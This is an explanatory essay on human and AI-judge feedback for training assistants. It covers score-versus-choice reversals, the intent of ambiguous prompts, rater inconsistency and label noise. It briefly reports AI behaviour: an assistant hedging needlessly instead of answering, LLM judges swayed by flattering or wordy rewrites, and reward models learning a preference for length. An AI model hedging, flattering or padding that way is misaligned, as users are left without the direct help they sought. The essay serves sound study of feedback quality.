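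Nvidia's data come closest to the missing comparison because raters scored both responses before choosing between them. Their scores and choices matched closely, but this could be because the raters wanted to be consistent.

Experiments with gambles have separated the effect of the kind of answer people give from the effect of seeing the options together. In the experiments reported in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, people either chose a gamble to play or named the lowest price they would sell it for, and they saw the gambles either together or separately. When people saw them separately, choosing and pricing both favoured the gambles with more variable payoffs, so the kind of answer did not change the order.

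### Three older explanations

Research on gambles began with a much clearer reversal than any in the data on AI responses. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Students first chose the bet they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet.

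Across six such pairs, 173 students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of the results. They chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher in 3.1%. Noise would produce both kinds of reversal about equally often. The students reported preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they were consistent, so they were not indifferent. In a smaller experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money, and the proportions were 32.1% and 4.8%.

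Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversal to how people reach each answer. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to be won and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but usually by too little. Someone choosing has no such starting point. In a second experiment, the size of the possible win affected only prices, and the size of the possible loss affected only choices.

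Raters using a 1-to-7 scale may start at the top and subtract points for faults. The guidelines in Bansal and colleagues' study invite this by defining 7 as a response the rater can't think of a way to improve. One rater explained a 7 by saying the response "met all requirements".

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) give the second explanation in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. People give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose than when they adjust one option until it is worth as much as the other. A follow-up study, *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found the same extra weight when people judged how strongly they preferred one option. Rating-scale scores gave the attribute less weight than choices did, but more than adjustments did.

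Suppose a rater is comparing two letters to a landlord and thinks correct legal advice matters most. Letter A is short and misstates the deadline for repairs, while letter B is long and gets it right. When asked to choose between them, the rater picks B because of the deadline alone. When asked to score them, the rater gives A the higher number because its brevity and tone make up for the error.

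Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) also found that the order of gambles changed with the kind of answer people gave, but their data didn't fit the theory that people shift weight from one attribute to another. They propose that people combine the same information by different rules. Under some conditions, people seemed to add the value of a gamble's odds to the value of its payoff when they rated attractiveness, and to multiply the two when they set prices.

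*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) considers whether people see options alone or together, rather than the kind of answer they give. Some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison, so they have little influence when people judge an option alone and more when they judge options side by side. In a later experiment (Hsee, 1998), people who saw one dinnerware set at a time judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets together preferred the larger one. Hsee, Blount, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) review many reversals of this kind.

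An AI response can contain broken pieces too. Suppose a second version of message A adds three links, two useful and one dead. A rater who scores A alone finds no fault and gives it a 7, while a rater who scores the second version alone takes off a point for the dead link. A rater who sees both versions side by side can tell that the second contains everything in A plus two working links.

### Which explanation fits the raters?

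According to the abstract of Bansal and colleagues' paper, raters gave denser responses higher scores but preferred accurate ones when choosing between responses. Hsee's explanation fits this best, because a rater can see that a response is detailed without reading another, but can easily miss a wrong date until a second response gives a different one. Tversky and colleagues' explanation also fits if raters consider accuracy the most important attribute.

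If comparing responses reveals errors, scores given side by side should shift towards accuracy as choices do, but if the act of choosing makes raters give accuracy more weight, the scores should shift less. The 58% disagreement between single and side-by-side scores weakly supports Hsee's explanation, but it could also be noise.

The pattern that both explanations are supposed to account for is doubtful. The researchers asked some raters to explain their verdicts, and two of the published examples show the opposite. In one, the instruction asked for a question with a blank in it and set several other conditions, and neither response met them all. Two of the three people choosing preferred the longer, livelier response, and one called the other response "kind of boring in comparison". The people scoring checked the conditions one by one and gave the livelier response a 2 and the other a 4.

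In the other example, a summary of a series of video games, all three people who chose between the two responses picked the more detailed one. The people who scored the responses gave it an average of 4 and the other response an average of 5, because one scorer gave a 2 to the detailed response, which "simply copies the input". If that scorer had given it a 5, the two responses would have tied.

Length made no visible difference across the whole dataset. In the human choices, the chosen and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, and responses that people scored 2 were about as long as those they scored 7. Length is only a rough measure of density, but an effect as general as the one the abstract describes would probably have produced some difference in length.

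Hsee's explanation can also be made to fit these examples. A written instruction gives a rater something to check a single response against, so failures to follow it are easy to see alone, while liveliness and completeness are easier to see by comparison. Tversky and colleagues' explanation fits poorly, since following the instruction is presumably what matters most, yet people gave it less weight when choosing. Because Hsee's explanation can fit both these examples and the opposite pattern, neither tests it. A test would need to name the hard-to-judge quality in advance and count reversals in each direction, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did. The 14% of reversals in Bansal and colleagues' data can't be sorted this way, because "response 1" and "response 2" are arbitrary labels.

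Raters can sometimes spot an inaccurate response without comparing it to another. When one response named the wrong record goalscorer for Manchester United, all three people who rated it on its own gave it a 1.

### Newer judges and irrelevant style

Studies with newer language models as judges suggest that comparing responses can give superficial differences more weight. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two responses a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing one to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. They tested four judges from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The rewriting flipped the verdict in about 35% of cases when the judge chose between the two responses and in about 9% when it scored each one alone. The three kinds of rewriting had similar effects.

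A flip isn't always a mistake, because the language model that rewrote the responses may have improved some of them. A second test avoids this problem. The researchers wrote prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, and generated pairs in which both responses followed every rule, so the right verdict on rule-following was a tie. When judges scored the responses, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When asked to pick the better response, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties and told them to consider only the rules.

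Scores looked better here partly because the test favors a judge that makes few distinctions. Two responses that follow every rule should both get a 7, and a judge that gives almost everything the same score will seldom change its verdict, but it would also miss small differences that matter.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a related gap between scores and choices for two small OpenAI models. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4o-mini's scores for the two responses differed by 0.19 points on average and GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.36, yet both models still picked winners. On many of the questions where the scores were nearly equal, the winner changed from one run to the next.

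These results are evidence against the idea that choosing between responses steers a judge towards accuracy. They also match the two published examples in which people chose the livelier or fuller response but scored it lower. They don't show that people are as easily distracted as the judges.

The tenant with the broken boiler sees only one reply, and in that respect a rater who scores a response alone is closer to the user's position. A difference in tone that shows only side by side may never matter to the tenant. But a wrong deadline matters even if nobody notices it. Seeing a second response can help the rater catch that kind of error, and so judge the reply better than the user could.

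### Testing in the format used for training

If the formats favour different qualities, an assistant trained on choices should look better when people test it with choices. Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo's feedback instead of human judgments to train two reward models, one on scores, by regression, and one on choices, with the Bradley–Terry loss. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Crowdworkers then compared the selected responses with those from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model, either by choosing between the two or by scoring each response alone.

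When people chose between two responses, Alpaca's ordinary responses beat DaVinci-003's 33.9% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Responses picked by a model trained on scores won 39.2% of the time, a gain of 5.3 points, and those picked by a model trained on choices won 45.1%, a gain of 11.2 points. When people scored the responses instead, the model trained on scores had the larger gain, 5.0 points compared with 4.3.

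Training on choices looked twice as good when people chose between responses and slightly worse when they scored them. With 553 instructions and one crowdworker per judgment, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of up to 3 points. The 5.9-point gap under choices is about twice that, while the 0.7-point gap under scores could easily be zero. The human results therefore support, for choices but not for scores, the claim that each format favours the model trained on it.

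The pattern is clearer with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. This table gives win rates against DaVinci-003 when the researchers repeated the experiment with RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model, as the reward model.

| What the reward model learned from | Win rate, judged by choices | Win rate, judged by scores |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Scores, by regression | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Scores turned into pairs | 45.0% | 46.0% |

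The training loss is probably not the cause, because the reward model in the last row learned with the same loss as the one trained on choices and still did better when the judge gave scores. The reward models seem to learn whatever GPT-3.5-Turbo responds to in each format. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both the training labels and the test verdicts, so a reward model that had picked up its tendencies would do well on the test whether or not those tendencies reflect quality. That may be why the effect was weaker when people judged.

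The effect also shrank when the researchers trained Alpaca further on the chosen responses instead of picking the best of 64. The assistants trained on the two kinds of feedback then differed by about one point under either test.

In Nvidia's results, the reward model trained on helpfulness scores did better on RewardBench than the one trained on plain choices, even though RewardBench tests models on choices. Nvidia's raters judged both responses to each prompt when scoring them, whereas GPT-3.5-Turbo scored each response without seeing the other.

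## Whose view of the user's intent does a verdict express?

Every format relies on the rater knowing what the user wanted, and the rater is rarely the user. If a rater misreads a request, their verdicts will push the assistant towards the wrong response, however carefully and consistently they judge and whichever format they use.

### Who wrote the prompt

| Judgments | Who wrote the prompt | Did the rater know what the writer meant? | Did the writer need an answer? |
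|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's rankings | Customers (80%) and raters (20%) | Usually had to guess | Some customers did |
| Anthropic's choices | The rater | Yes | Probably not |
| Llama 2's graded choices | The rater | Yes | Probably not |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The rater, in an earlier chat | Yes, from memory | Yes, at the time |

InstructGPT's raters often had little text from which to judge the user's intent. Half of the prompts whose responses they ranked were no longer than 64 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 50 words, and a quarter were no longer than about 15 words. The examples Ouyang and colleagues published, which their researchers modelled on real prompts, include the three-word request "start with where". Raters could skip prompts this unclear, but they still marked about 8% of the reward model's prompts as ambiguous and the same share of the test prompts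 as unclear in intent. These figures leave out any prompt that a rater confidently misread.

The customers' own needs are also uncertain. OpenAI took their prompts from the Playground, a web page for trying out its models, and left out requests from finished products. The boiler prompt could have come from a developer testing a chatbot for a letting agency rather than from someone whose boiler needed repair. Ouyang and colleagues point out that customers and the people who use their products may want different things. For example, a company may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. The raters couldn't see how anyone would use a response.

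Anthropic's and Llama 2's raters wrote prompts as paid work. Someone who invents a request also has to invent what would satisfy it, and may do so only after seeing the two responses.

The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came closest to being real users, because they judged new responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. The study also tested whether an outside judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, could stand in for them. GPT-5.2 received each question, stored facts about the person, and two responses, only one of which drew on those facts. On the 291 pairs where people had a clear preference, GPT-5.2 picked the response they preferred 58.1% of the time. Always picking the response that ignored the stored facts would have scored 55.0%, about one standard error lower.

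GPT-5.2 also chose the personalised response about 67% of the time, compared with 45% for the people themselves. Having facts about a person therefore didn't enable the model to predict what that person wanted from a particular question. Human strangers might do better, but the study didn't include any.

### Same format, different question

Instructions can reverse what a pairwise choice means. Anthropic's raters used the same interface to pick the more helpful response for one dataset and the more harmful response for the red-teaming dataset. If a red-teaming rater pretends to plan a bank robbery, the more harmful response is usually the one that best satisfies the request, and the developer trains the assistant to avoid it. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one kind of choice did much worse than chance on the other. Raters also decided for themselves what "helpful"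 and "harmful" meant, so two raters with the same instruction may have been answering different questions.

OpenAI also changed its instructions, putting helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. They left that for later work because acceptable risk differs between applications and the model might also refuse innocent requests. The final evaluations therefore tested the model against a standard that its reward model had not learned.

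Instructions can also pull raters away from what the user wanted. OpenAI told its raters to reward responses that admit uncertainty. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict it accurately and listed several possible outcomes. Someone who asks that question probably wants to know the most likely outcome, which Ouyang and colleagues think is that the pumpkin would explode completely. They suspect that their instruction is partly why the model hedges.

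A verdict that follows instructions partly expresses the view of whoever wrote them. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI amended their raters' instructions during the project and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. When they hired raters, they also looked for about 75% agreement with their own rankings. They accept that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences.

For borderline cases, OpenAI asked its raters which response they would rather receive, though they could only imagine being the user. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also chose the answer they would prefer to receive, but they had asked the questions themselves, so their choices were direct evidence of what the user wanted.

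### When a prompt has several readings

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why raters disagree, using two datasets with several verdicts per pair of responses. In MultiPref, four people compared each of 10,000 pairs. For Nvidia's HelpSteer2, the researchers inferred each rater's preference from the scores for the two responses, and included the pairs that Nvidia had dropped because raters disagreed too much. Raters favoured opposite responses on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone gave a tie or a slight preference.

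They then sorted samples of these pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The table leaves out disagreements over refusals, which were common only in MultiPref. One ambiguous prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. The two responses followed different but reasonable readings of the prompt. One introduced itself as a server, and the other displayed the server's command prompt and waited for input.

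Multiplying the shares suggests that ambiguous prompts contributed to disagreement on about 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures are rough because the researchers sorted only a small sample by hand and agreed with one another moderately well (a kappa of about 0.6).

The true share of disagreements that are about intent is probably higher. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the prompts and responses and did not ask the raters. In one pair, both responses answered whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one in 356 words and the other in 53. The researchers class the raters' disagreement as a difference in taste about length. But one rater may have pictured a user standing in a shop and another a user planning an anniversary present, in which case both were judging intent. Disagreements about technical level may also be about intent,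 since the right level depends on who is asking.

Raters' backgrounds can also affect how they read an unclear prompt. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the causes of disagreement into the text, the task design, and the raters, and notes that these interact. Ambiguous wording can lead different groups to systematically different interpretations, so averaging over more raters from one group would not remove the difference.

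Reward models trained on majority verdicts mostly miss these disagreements. On HelpSteer2, a regression model scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 points apart when they disagreed, and 0.86 points apart when most called a tie. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to favor one reading of an unclear prompt almost as strongly as it favors a clearly better answer.

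A model can instead ask the user what they meant. OpenAI's evaluation instructions counted this as helpful when a request is too confusing. Language models used as judges seem to rate clarifying questions less favorably. Zhang and colleagues had one such model score responses to ambiguous prompts out of 10. Responses that covered several readings averaged 8.48, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. They also found six ambiguous prompts in a public benchmark where one of the competing models had asked for clarification, and its response lost on five of them.

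Human raters may have a similar blind spot. A rater who is sure the user in the speech example wants a finished speech will see a question about what kind of help they need as a delay. Only a rater who has noticed the other readings of the request can see the question's value. If few raters notice them, training on their choices between responses will teach the assistant to guess, even though most users might have preferred the question.

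### Does the rater have a view at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some verdicts express no view. They start from Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which researchers asked people the same political questions months apart. For several questions, the two sets of answers had little relation to each other. Many people seem to have had no opinion and to have answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

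Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' verdicts into four types:

- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone with no view. Asked to choose between two messages to the landlord that differ by a comma, the rater clicks one because the page requires it.
- A **constructed preference** is one that the rater builds on the spot from whatever comes to mind. The rater prefers the finished speech today because the word "Saturday" suggests a deadline, and prefers advice on nerves tomorrow.
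- A **measurement artifact** comes from the task itself, for example when the rater misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the response.
- A **genuine preference** stays the same over time and when the wording of the question changes, and it predicts what the person actually does.

They suggest excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, redesigning tasks that produce constructed preferences, fixing whatever causes the artifacts, and training on the genuine preferences.

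This scheme fits questions about values better than questions about intent. A rater with no interest in boilers can still work out what the tenant wants, and raters normally make such judgments on the spot because they have no stored opinion about a stranger's request. But a rater with a genuine and stable preference for long messages will keep choosing the wrong message. The better test is whether a verdict matches what the user would have chosen, which the researchers didn't have the data to check.

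### The tests on PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether people scored similar items consistently in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. The researchers compared the scores that the same person gave to two very similar items, and called them inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. Fifteen points on a 0-to-100 scale is slightly less than one step on a 1-to-7 scale, so some of these people would have looked consistent on a Likert scale.

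In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person had scored an identical response to the same prompt twice, with scores 35 points apart on average. The researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

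These 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which topics people can have preferences about. If the person who scored the greeting saw several greetings at once, they may have scored each relative to the others, so a different set of greetings could explain a different score.

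The PluriHarms test used seven pairs of prompts, three of which the researchers judged to have the same meaning in different words. For those three pairs, 17% of the scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in other technical language. A rater who didn't understand the second request would give the same scores, which would reflect a gap in knowledge rather than the lack of a preference.

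The test with the largest effect removed the less consistent raters, which changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. According to the paper's abstract, this filter also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on the 100-point scale. In the detailed results, however, 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who found prompts more harmful, and the less consistent half. If the halves are the same size, removing one would move the average by about half the gap, or 6.6 points.

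Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not random, because it is associated with more lenient ratings. The scale may explain part of that link. If someone scores every prompt between 90 and 100, their two scores for the same prompt can never differ by 15 points, so a filter for consistency will tend to keep people who find nearly everything harmful. Those people's ratings may be stable but no better founded.

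### Do the results apply to choices?

Neither dataset's scores measure how well a response met the user's intent, and PluriHarms doesn't include responses at all. A pairwise choice would remove some of the inconsistency, because a change in the rater's generosity affects both responses alike.

A change in what the rater is looking for would also affect pairwise choices. The person who found the neutral answer balanced one day and evasive another might choose it over a blunt answer the first time and reject it the second. Non-attitudes would affect these choices too, but the harm depends on which responses are being compared. If raters choose at random between two equally good greetings, the Bradley–Terry model correctly estimates that the greetings are about equal. If they choose at random between a finished speech and an outline, it also estimates that those are about equal, although the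 user may badly need one of them.

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract opinions. They also think people probably have stable preferences where one response is clearly better. Preferring a usable message to one that breaks off, for example, rarely requires settled views. They are concerned about judgments involving values, such as harm or political neutrality, and about ambiguous requests. The limited evidence on choices fits this. In the three-day retest described earlier, people repeated "much better" verdicts more often than "slightly better" ones, though the difference could be chance.

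In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and explained their choices on a separate page. For four of the pairs, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. People noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant defended that answer as providing "specific and accurate information".

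The result doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The participants could no longer see both responses, and they had little reason to doubt what they read on the website. Someone can choose a response for a good reason and, a minute later, forget which of two unfamiliar texts it was. Some explanations matched the response the person had originally chosen, so those people had kept part of their first judgment. Wu would have had to ask participants to choose again to find out whether their choices were stable.

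### What each format leaves out

| What the rater records | What the developer can't tell apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, with no tie allowed | A preference and no view | Two messages that differ by a comma |
| A tie | "Equally good" and "I can't tell" | A speech and an outline, when the rater doesn't know which the user needs |
| A full ranking | A considered order and one filled in to finish the task | The middle places in a list of nine |
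| A score of 4 | A mediocre response and a good one judged by a high standard | An answer that seems balanced or evasive |

Like a tie, the label "negligibly better / unsure" in Llama 2's data doesn't distinguish a small difference between responses from a rater's uncertainty. When two responses were similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, OpenAI's evaluation instructions required raters to decide which was more likely to harm someone, and to record a tie if the task didn't make this clear. A tie could therefore mean that both responses were safe or that the rater couldn't tell which was dangerous.

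A developer is unlikely to notice when raters with no preference are forced to choose. If raters choose at random on a fifth of pairs, about a tenth of the labels will differ from those careful raters would have given. Wu swapped labels at random in Anthropic's data and retrained two reward models. With a tenth of the labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on pairs fell by only 0.9 points, which a routine check would probably miss. The gap between its scores for chosen and rejected responses shrank faster, and halved when about 16% of labels were swapped. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%.

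When half the labels were swapped, so that they carried no information, the correlation between the smaller model's scores and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. If raters have no view, the assistant may therefore learn to write longer responses that nobody asked for.

### Changing the question

The simplest remedy is to let raters answer "I can't tell". Ghafouri and colleagues cite opinion-survey research in which adding a "don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. The effect could be different for people who judge AI responses. Raters paid by the task, for instance, have a reason to choose that option whenever a comparison is hard.

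A developer would learn more if raters had separate buttons for "I can't tell which is better" and "I can't tell what the user wanted." The first suggests that the responses are close or that the rater lacks the knowledge to compare them, while the second is about the prompt. OpenAI's skip option was meant for the second case, but skipping a prompt also removes it from the data, so the reward model never learns that a clarifying question would be a good response to it. A developer who kept those prompts could use them to train the assistant to ask.

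Another remedy is to have the person who wrote the prompt judge the responses. This removes the guess about intent, but the verdict can still be unreliable. Users can't always check facts, and the memory study's participants repeated only about two-thirds of their preferences after three days. Their preferences were also related to presentation. When *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fitted a model to the clear preferences, the two strongest predictors were having more headings than the other response and being longer. Longer answers may have contained more of what people wanted, but the study can't separate that from a liking for length.

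Developers can also ask raters to write down their reasons, but reasons given afterwards may be unreliable. When choices were swapped, people's explanations for responses they had rejected were as long as their genuine ones and took as long to write. Wu also cites an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned its position, and they explained their choice by differences that didn't exist.

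Raters should find it harder to invent a reason if they give it before choosing, and Wu recommends having them state their criteria first. To judge intent, a rater could read the prompt and write one sentence about what the user wants before seeing any response. If one rater writes "a message to send" and another writes "advice on the law", the developer knows that they disagree about what the tenant wants. If both write the same sentence but choose differently, the cause is probably taste or a mistake. Writing the sentence takes little time, and it would have helped with the pairs that Zhang and colleagues had to sort by guesswork.

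The last remedy is to repeat items. Ghafouri and colleagues propose showing raters the same item at a later date, the same question in different words, or the same responses in a different order. They think a small set of repeated items is affordable. A few repeats can't show whether a particular verdict was genuine, because someone answering by coin toss would give the same answer twice half the time and three times in a row a quarter of the time. Repeats are more useful for finding the kinds of prompt on which many raters change their minds. Screening raters in advance probably won't replace repeats, since demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms.

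Repeating items also can't reveal a misreading that a rater applies consistently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical, and each can pass every consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria. When raters judge intent, the interviewer would also need to ask what they thought the user was trying to do.
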